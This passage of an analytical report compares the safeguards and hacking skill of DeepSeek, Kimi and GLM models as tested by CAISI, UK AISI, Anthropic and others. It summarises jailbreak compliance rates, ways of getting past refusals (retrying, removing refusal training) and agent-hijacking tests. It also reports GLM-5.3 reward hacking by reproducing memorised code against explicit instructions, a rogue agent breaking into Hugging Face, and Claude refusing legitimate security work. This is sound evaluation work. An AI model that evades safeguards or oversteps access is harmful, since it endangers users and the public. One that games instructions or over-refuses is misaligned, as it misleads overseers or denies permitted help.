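| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. The widest gaps were in hacking. Daily Security Review reported that American models solved between 20% and 80% more problems in software engineering and cybersecurity. These percentages are also relative differences. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in published software, the best American score was 12 percentage points above V3.1's. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the gap was 33.5 points.

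A small part of the Cybench gap might come from cheating. In a separate review of test transcripts, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by looking up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Three of the 40 puzzles would account for at most 7.5 percentage points, so GPT-5 would still have a large lead without them.

DeepSeek's weaker hacking skills would reduce the harm that its weak safeguards allow, but probably wouldn't fully offset it. A very crude estimate of a criminal's chance of getting useful help is the model's response rate on the jailbreak test multiplied by its Cybench score. This gives about 33% for R1-0528 and, using the American group's response rate of 8%, about 6% for GPT-5. The two tests used different tasks, so neither number is a real probability. They only illustrate that a model with half the skill can still be more useful to a criminal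 if it almost never refuses.

The trend within DeepSeek's own models may be more troubling than the gap with GPT-5. On CAISI's evidence, DeepSeek's capabilities were growing quickly and its safeguards were not keeping up. V3.1 scored more than twice as high on Cybench as R1, which was only seven months older. Yet V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528, which was also older and slightly less capable at hacking.

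### Party narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. It counted the inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American reference models did.

The underlying rates were low. Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice that of the American models in English and four to six times as high in Chinese.

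CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights, without the filters DeepSeek applies to its own chatbot. The bias must therefore come from training, and a company that runs the model on its own servers will get the same bias.

R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025, according to its Kimi evaluation. This is a reason not to treat political bias as a sign of poor security. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by December, so the new scores, which are higher, can't be compared with those from September.

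### Cost and adoption

DeepSeek's reputation rested partly on low prices, but CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or more attempts to finish a job. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported that DeepSeek models cost 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5-mini.

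People were nonetheless using DeepSeek's models heavily. In the four weeks after its release, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model had received in its first month, according to Ticong. Developers were also adapting Chinese models, and Daily Security Review reported that, by some measures, modified versions of these models outnumbered those of the major American providers' models combined. A modified version may have stronger or weaker safeguards than the original, so CAISI's rates don't necessarily apply to it.

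### What CAISI did not test

All three Chinese models in the evaluation came from DeepSeek, so the results are no evidence about Qwen, Kimi or GLM, although people often cite the results as findings about Chinese AI. They were also slightly out of date when published, because DeepSeek had just released V3.2, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out.

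The evaluation's coverage of weapons was thin. CAISI listed harmful biology among the subjects of its jailbreak test but did not name chemical weapons. The 94% figure combines all the subjects, so it doesn't show how often R1-0528 answered the biological requests. If a third of the requests were about biology, though, R1-0528 must have answered at least 82% of those, even if all its refusals were on that subject.

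The evaluation also did not cover DeepSeek's app or its paid service, where the company can add its own filters. In its later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warned that tests run through a developer's service may give different results from tests on downloaded weights, especially for security and safeguards.

Some readers took the report as proof that DeepSeek's weights contained spyware. Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, replied that the report offered no evidence of backdoors or of data leaving a user's machine. He was right, but an agent that a stranger can hijack by email is dangerous to its user even if its developer is honest. The remedy is to restrict what the agent can do and screen what it reads. An agent built on GPT-5 would need the same precautions.

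CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick, calling the findings preliminary and limited to the areas it had tested. MeriTalk quoted CAISI's warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and its statement that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". That disclaimer is stricter than the evidence requires, since an 86-point gap on jailbreaks surely shows that the American reference models were better at refusing those requests. The disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the heading of NIST's summary, which referred to DeepSeek's "shortcomings and risks" without qualification.

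## Did Chinese models released from late 2025 to July 2026 have better safeguards?

One did, at least in some respects. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, refused most openly malicious hacking requests and withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried on it. No DeepSeek model came close to this in 2025. But GLM-5.2 also readily helped with exploit development when the request didn't mention a crime, and the evidence on the other Chinese models of the period is either less favorable or missing. Government testers measured each new model's capabilities but often left out its refusals.

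### Two evaluations without a safeguards test

After DeepSeek, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on November 6, 2025. It measured the model's capability, adoption and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

K2 Thinking's hacking scores were mixed. It solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, up from 36.7% for V3.1, but both models solved 40% of the Cybench puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. K2 Thinking was stronger in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. GPT-5 scored 91.8%, which is about level because the set has only 58 problems.

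K2 Thinking was therefore somewhat better at hacking than V3.1, but CAISI's results don't show whether it would have helped a criminal hack. This matters less because few people adopted the model. A month after its release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a tenth as often as R1 at the same age and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

That winter, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, 2026) compared a Qwen model from Alibaba with American models. GPT-5.2 had the most balanced results, but every model was weak under adversarial testing, so the contrast between Chinese and American models was less stark than in CAISI's DeepSeek report.

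CAISI again left safeguards out when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its headline figure was a lag of about eight months, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's trend lines for the United States and China were also about eight months apart.

The difference in scores shows the practical gap between the models better than the lag in months does. GPT-5.5's 460-point advantage over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

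The eight-month lag is also an average over five equally weighted fields, and the gap varied widely between them. V4 Pro was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and three points behind on one of the mathematics tests. It was 34 points behind on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, and 39 points behind on a set of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. The British testers measured the lag in hacking alone, which is more relevant to somebody worried about cyberattacks.

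UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also provides some evidence about V4 Pro's safeguards. During the hacking tests, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got past these refusals by trying the task again a few times. A safeguard that fails when the user repeats the request will hardly delay an attacker. However, the testers were measuring skill, and they published no refusal rate to compare with other models'.

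### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was the fullest government test of a Chinese model's safeguards since the DeepSeek evaluation. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026. CAISI completed the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. The comparison models included DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and several models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

For hacking, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for attack ideas, working exploits, sabotage and ways to evade common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have honest uses that a model could reasonably help with. CAISI sent each model the plain requests, then sent them again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It measured compliance and how many of the keywords needed for a useful answer appeared in each response.

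GLM-5.2 complied with a low share of the requests, with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. That is a good reason to measure detail as well as compliance, since a jailbroken model may comply and still write nothing useful.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak nine months earlier. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 test mixed hacking with biology and other subjects. But GLM-5.2 was tested with the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, which should, if anything, have made its test harder. So GLM-5.2 is very probably better than R1-0528 at refusing openly malicious hacking requests.

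CAISI got a different result when it changed the kind of task. It used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model receives a version of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It works as an agent, running tools and reading the results, for up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages passed before a model's safeguards stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused in any of the ten tasks.

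GLM-5.2 may have had a slight tendency to refuse that a test of only ten tasks missed, but it can't have had a strong one. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of the ten about one time in eighteen.

Helping with a task that mentions no crime is not necessarily a failure of safeguards. Security engineers build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that always refused would be useless for that work. But if GLM-5.2 decides mostly by whether the user admits to bad intentions, its refusals will stop careless or naive criminals but not those who know to hide their purpose. I think such refusals are still useful, since many people who misuse software are careless, but they protect much less than the low compliance rate alone suggests.

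The biology results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. R1's limited knowledge was some reassurance in early 2025, but there is less reassurance now. CAISI measured R1 at 72.6% on GPQA and GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on the Diamond questions, within about four points of GPT-5.5. These are general science questions unrelated to weapons, and CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's sensitive answers were right. But a model with that much scientific knowledge is less likely to get all the important details wrong.

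The American models also had their developers' filters running in these tests while GLM-5.2 had none, which affects how one should read the comparison.

### Resistance to hijacking

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking. CAISI built a simulated workplace in which the agent handled emails, calendar events and documents, and planted attacks in all three. Each attack had one of four goals, making twelve combinations of location and goal. For each combination, CAISI ran the public attack it had picked in separate trials as the strongest against the model being tested. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

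Public attacks are the easiest to defend against, because developers can find them and train against them. CAISI's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that new attacks can work much better. In CAISI's automated search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one attack goal and one delivery method, with five runs, and CAISI said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than the other open-weight models.

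Even so, this is a real change from the DeepSeek models of 2025. Z.ai may have had a commercial reason for it, since hijacking hurts its own customers, while most of the people at risk from a biological weapon aren't its customers. CAISI's results fit that explanation but can't confirm it.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals at all

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it more harshly. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

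This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. But the two results are probably consistent, because the testers seem to have made different kinds of requests. SaferAI took its hacking tasks from a benchmark of skill, and such tasks usually just describe a technical problem. They resemble CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 also didn't refuse.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, so it must have declined some, but SaferAI saw no refusals. SaferAI's "dual-use" tasks, which by definition have legitimate purposes, may have been milder than CAISI's questions, but nobody can be sure without seeing both sets. Neither SaferAI's result nor CAISI's 30 hacking requests should be quoted alone, because the first suggests that GLM-5.2 had no safeguards and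 the second that it had good ones.

If Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly every task in a hacking benchmark, it would probably also have refused many security engineers who needed the same help for legitimate work. Some other American models were less strict. The Next Web also reported that the research group Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

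### How far behind were these models at hacking?

Weak safeguards do more harm in a more capable model, so GLM-5.2's compliance matters more the closer its hacking skill is to that of the best closed models. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both Chinese.

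For each open model, the testers found a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates. They used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems suited to a data analyst with no security background to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

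The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into and move through by itself. The main one, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

The headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it fits V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the cyber range, V4 Pro scored below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore have been more than seven months.

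CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are close to the British ones. CAISI also matched the model's hacking skill to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and it matched overall capability to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. So the eight-month and four-to-seven-month estimates don't conflict. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for V4 Pro across five fields, while the British estimate is for hacking and rests mainly on a stronger model released two months later.

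The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, on bounded tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research into real targets. The model did best on the bounded tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It solved three that required several exploitation steps and a new approach when the first attempt failed. In the British range it typically stalled at step 11. UK AISI cautioned that a stall like this might come from too little hacking skill or from trouble keeping a long plan going, and that it couldn't tell which from the results.

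A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in skill if the frontier has just moved. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the British testers had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump. CAISI scored it at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The British testers declined to predict whether Chinese developers would need four months or a year to make the same jump.

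The open models were far cheaper, which partly makes up for their weaker performance. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help a good deal with occasional refusals and with steps that V4 Pro completes only sometimes, but not with steps it can never complete.

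### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that they had run only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The testers found that K3's safeguards never prevented it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the evaluation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* said the model had assisted "without pushback", which goes slightly beyond the testers' wording, because K3 could have refused occasionally, as V4 Pro did, without preventing the work. The testers gave no refusal rate and reported nothing on openly malicious requests, biology or hijacking. Nobody had published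 a test of whether K3 would refuse CAISI's 30 malicious requests, as GLM-5.2 did.

The capability results were more detailed. An attacker builds an exploit in stages: making the program crash, learning to read and change its memory, taking control of what it does next, and finally making it run any code the attacker chooses. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, gives the attacker control of the target. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 reached it on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average.

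ExploitBench also gives credit for the earlier stages. K3 scored 32.2% on it, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and well behind the leading American models at 76.2%, according to The Decoder. A few weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower on the same benchmark, and the highest score it gave any model was 57.2%. The 76.2% must therefore reflect newer American models, a different set-up or both, so scores from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

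On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, so K3 can do this, but ten attempts are too few to show how often. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path to the end.

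The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, which is what the 28.5 steps reflect. An ordinary customer of those models would have got less help.

K3 had strong general scores but was far behind at hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Claude, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the company of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, American filters kept a dangerous skill out of a rival's training data as well as stopping individual users. The support for this explanation is thin, because outsiders can't inspect Moonshot's training methods, and building browser exploits is hard enough that a newer developer might lag at it anyway.

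### What the results support

The table lists each model by its release date.

| Model | Released | Tester | Safeguards result | Capability result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | CAISI | Not tested | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; 40% on Cybench against GPT-5's 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | Not tested | About eight months behind the American frontier overall |
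| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | UK AISI | Occasional refusals of hacking tasks, overcome by retrying | Five months behind on short hacking tasks, more than seven on the range |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests and none of ten exploit tasks; answered more biology questions than American models and fewer than other Chinese ones; no public attack hijacked it | Six months behind overall, four in hacking |
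| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | SaferAI, via The Next Web | Refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Did not prevent exploit development or offensive operations | 0 of 41 full exploits against an average of 20; step 17 of 32 against 28.5 |

Chinese models clearly became more capable. At hacking, each new leading Chinese model outperformed the last, and K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack that GLM-5.2 had gotten only a third of the way through.

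Chinese models released from late 2025 to July 2026 show no trend toward better safeguards. GLM-5.2 was better than DeepSeek's 2025 models at refusing openly malicious requests and resisting hijacking, but it is one model from one developer, Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did worse in the same assessment. K3 was newer and more capable than GLM-5.2, but its safeguards hindered testers no more than GLM-5.2's had on exploit tasks. No tester had run the same safeguards test on two generations of models from one Chinese company, which would be needed to show that the company was improving. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gives little reason to assume that Z.ai was improving. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated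 attempts.

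## How strong were the safeguards of GLM-5.3?

GLM-5.3 refused most direct harmful requests, but simple attempts to get around its refusals usually worked. The model's developer, a security firm, two government bodies and the rival company Anthropic published assessments of it between August 14 and October 30, 2026. Only Anthropic set out to measure the safeguards. The others mainly measured the model's hacking skill, which determines how much harm it can do if its safeguards fail.

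### What Z.ai announced in August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its own scores for the model on three hacking benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Baptista and Chen explained that Mythos 5 is a version of Claude without cybersecurity safeguards, and that Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. The two models were effectively level, because the difference was about ten of the test's 1,507 tasks. But Mythos 5 was clearly better at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a timed test of 869 tasks, Mythos 5 built 247 working attacks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 built 130.

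Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since it had given the model hacking exercises during training, according to Axios. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from the later stages of training.

Z.ai described protections that included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. These were supposed to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work, such as fixing bugs or teaching security. Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights, by two weeks, to finish its safety work. During the delay, people used the model through Z.ai's own service and coding tools, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so the company could still screen and monitor their use.

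Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was delaying the release of weights for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the guardrails as temporary. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

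It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai's model card reports results on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals.

### Which protections survived the release

Z.ai released the weights around the end of August, two weeks after the launch. The trained refusals were the only protections it had described that came with the weights. The screening and monitoring systems were not included because they were system-level safeguards.

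Z.ai had also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It could keep that promise for downloaded copies only if the public model lacked the relevant skills or reliably refused to use them. In later government tests, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores were close to or above the one Z.ai had announced before the release, so the two weeks of safety work had not noticeably reduced the model's ability to build attacks. Restricting those functions in downloaded copies therefore depended entirely on the model's refusals.

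Its size is a modest obstacle. The model needs data-centre hardware, which rules out a laptop but not a rented server.

### Anthropic's attempts to get past the refusals

On September 29, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's study, which included tests in a simulated world. When the testers directly asked GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system, it refused. They then tried three techniques for getting around the refusal, 50 times each, and the model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. Vonk (2026) reports these details in *Open weights, no brakes*. He is a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own hardware, so he had no obvious reason to make an open model look bad.

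The success rate rose with the attacker's control over the model. The weakest technique, which worked 64% of the time, needed only an ordinary user's access. The other two required kinds of control that people have over a downloaded copy but not over a closed model. With only fifty attempts, the true rate for the weakest technique could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 77%, though even 49% would be a poor result for the safeguards.

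Anthropic also compared the original model with a copy from which it had removed the refusal training. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered copy refused between 2% and 12%, and performed as well as the original on science questions. Anthropic estimated that removing the training cost a few thousand dollars in computing time and that an experienced team could do it for less. Most attackers wouldn't have to do it themselves, since modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

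Fasano and colleagues wrote that the same attacks "did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models", but they could try only one of the three on Claude. Claude refused when they used the technique that needs only ordinary access. The other two require control that Anthropic's service doesn't give users. Only the 64% result therefore compares how well the models resist an attack. The 92% and 100% results show what Anthropic gains by keeping its weights private, and would probably be similar for an American open-weight model.

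The study also described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". That is a fair description of what a moderately determined attacker would face, but it is too strong if it means the model would help anyone who asked, since it refused over 90% of plainly harmful requests. Vonk pointed out that Anthropic didn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay. He thought both companies could be right, because Z.ai may have strengthened refusals that others could then remove.

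Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study supports the view that a responsible developer does not release its weights. Fasano and colleagues ended by asking governments to test the model's successors, a request that could be sincere and still serve Anthropic's interests. The study is easier to check than Anthropic's early claims about DeepSeek R1, because it gives numbers and anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on the public weights. Other testers have since confirmed that the model is skilled at hacking, but none of them has repeated the bypass tests.

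### Why another tester saw no refusals

Irregular, the security firm that had tested GLM-5.2, ran the officially released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the tasks.

Anthropic, by contrast, found that the original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The results probably differ because Irregular's scenarios asked for offensive work inside a test environment, where the harm was less clear. GLM-5.2's results had differed in the same way, probably for the same reason. If so, the new training had not fixed the main weakness of GLM-5.2's refusals, which was that they depended on users revealing bad intentions.

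### How much skill was behind the refusals?

CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, reported results only on the model's cyber capabilities. In July, CAISI had also tested GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. It tested those American models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison understates how useful GLM-5.3 could be to an attacker relative to an American model as ordinarily offered, with its safeguards on.

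Anthropic's exploit results point to a similar lag. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. On a second test, which asked models to take full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. In July, the British testers had declined to guess whether a Chinese developer would need four months or a year to match that spring's jump in hacking ability. Mythos Preview dated from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so on this evidence it took about four months.

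News reports sometimes shorten the comparison to "Mythos", which is misleading because Mythos 5 is a later and stronger model. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks.

The Japanese AI Safety Institute, a government body, published a note on October 30 that also covered only capability. In its first test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute checked the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the program that scores the attacks. It then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to its tools, mostly to do with whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. After the changes, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2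 scored 3.37.

Changing the settings raised the measured skill almost fourteenfold. With only the lower result, the institute could have reported in good faith that GLM-5.3 was worse at hacking than its predecessor. It cautioned that failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks a skill, since attackers can change the conditions too. Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, it had concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

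After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level in eight tasks, and in seven of them it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 did not reach that level in any task. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679.

Four organisations gave GLM-5.3 a score on ExploitBench, but they counted different things.

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit, combining what the model achieved across three versions of each task's result | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
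| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Partial credit, one attempt | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks only, each attempt counted | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |

The three partial-credit scores agree fairly well, and CAISI's is higher than the developer's own, so Z.ai doesn't seem to have exaggerated its result. Anthropic's figure is much lower only because Anthropic gives no credit for an unfinished attack. The comparisons in the last column are less reliable. The best American model got a perfect score on CAISI's version of the test, so that version can't show how far ahead it was. The Japanese institute re-ran the two GLM models, but not Opus 4.8, with the better settings.

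CAISI and Z.ai disagreed more about ExploitGym. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the tasks in six hours, about half as many as Mythos 5. CAISI scored it at 9.4%, about a fifth of the best American score of 44.4%. CAISI may have used a stronger American model or different time limits. Either way, the lag varies considerably between tasks, which a single figure of four months doesn't show.

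### From test exercises to real attacks

A real browser has further defences around the component that ExploitBench attacks, so the Japanese institute warned that a top result in that test isn't the same as breaking into somebody's computer.

Two sessions at Anthropic came closer to real conditions. In one, a researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a day as it examined a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits for about $20. These results are impressive, but two sessions run by specialists don't show how often the models would succeed or how well a novice would do with them.

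Irregular's scenarios tested whether the model could carry an attack through several dependent stages across a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Counting every scenario completed at least once can overstate a model's reliability, but it is a reasonable way to judge danger because an attacker may need only one success.

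### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also found a reason to be careful with some of the capability scores. In one test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen many of these programs during training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which takes much less skill than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code.

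Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's results relative to theirs. Memory of this kind also can't explain the flaws found in Anthropic's browser session, because nobody had known about them. But ExploitBench is built from known flaws, and the Japanese institute couldn't tell whether the model had worked out its attacks or partly remembered published ones.

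Using memory broke no rule in that test. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did, word for word, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the result that earns a reward while ignoring the conditions attached to it. Pogorelec's account gives no rate for these violations, so their frequency can't be compared with another model's.

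A model that ignores instructions puts its user at risk, whereas one that refuses too little puts other people at risk from its user. Strengthening GLM-5.3's refusals would not necessarily make it better at staying within the limits of a task. Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more access or autonomy.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report, AsiaOne noted.

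### The benefit to defenders

Z.ai had defended the release in August by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control who gets them. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and to give defenders access to the model.

Fasano and colleagues partly agreed, judging that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could use the same capabilities to secure their systems. According to Baptista and Chen, for example, Hugging Face said in July that it had used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems.

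Defenders can also benefit without public weights. Organisations in Anthropic's limited-access scheme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But somebody has to choose the members, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may be left out. GLM-5.3 is most valuable to defenders like that volunteer. Whether they gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find, which none of these tests measured.

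## What safety results have Chinese developers and testers published?

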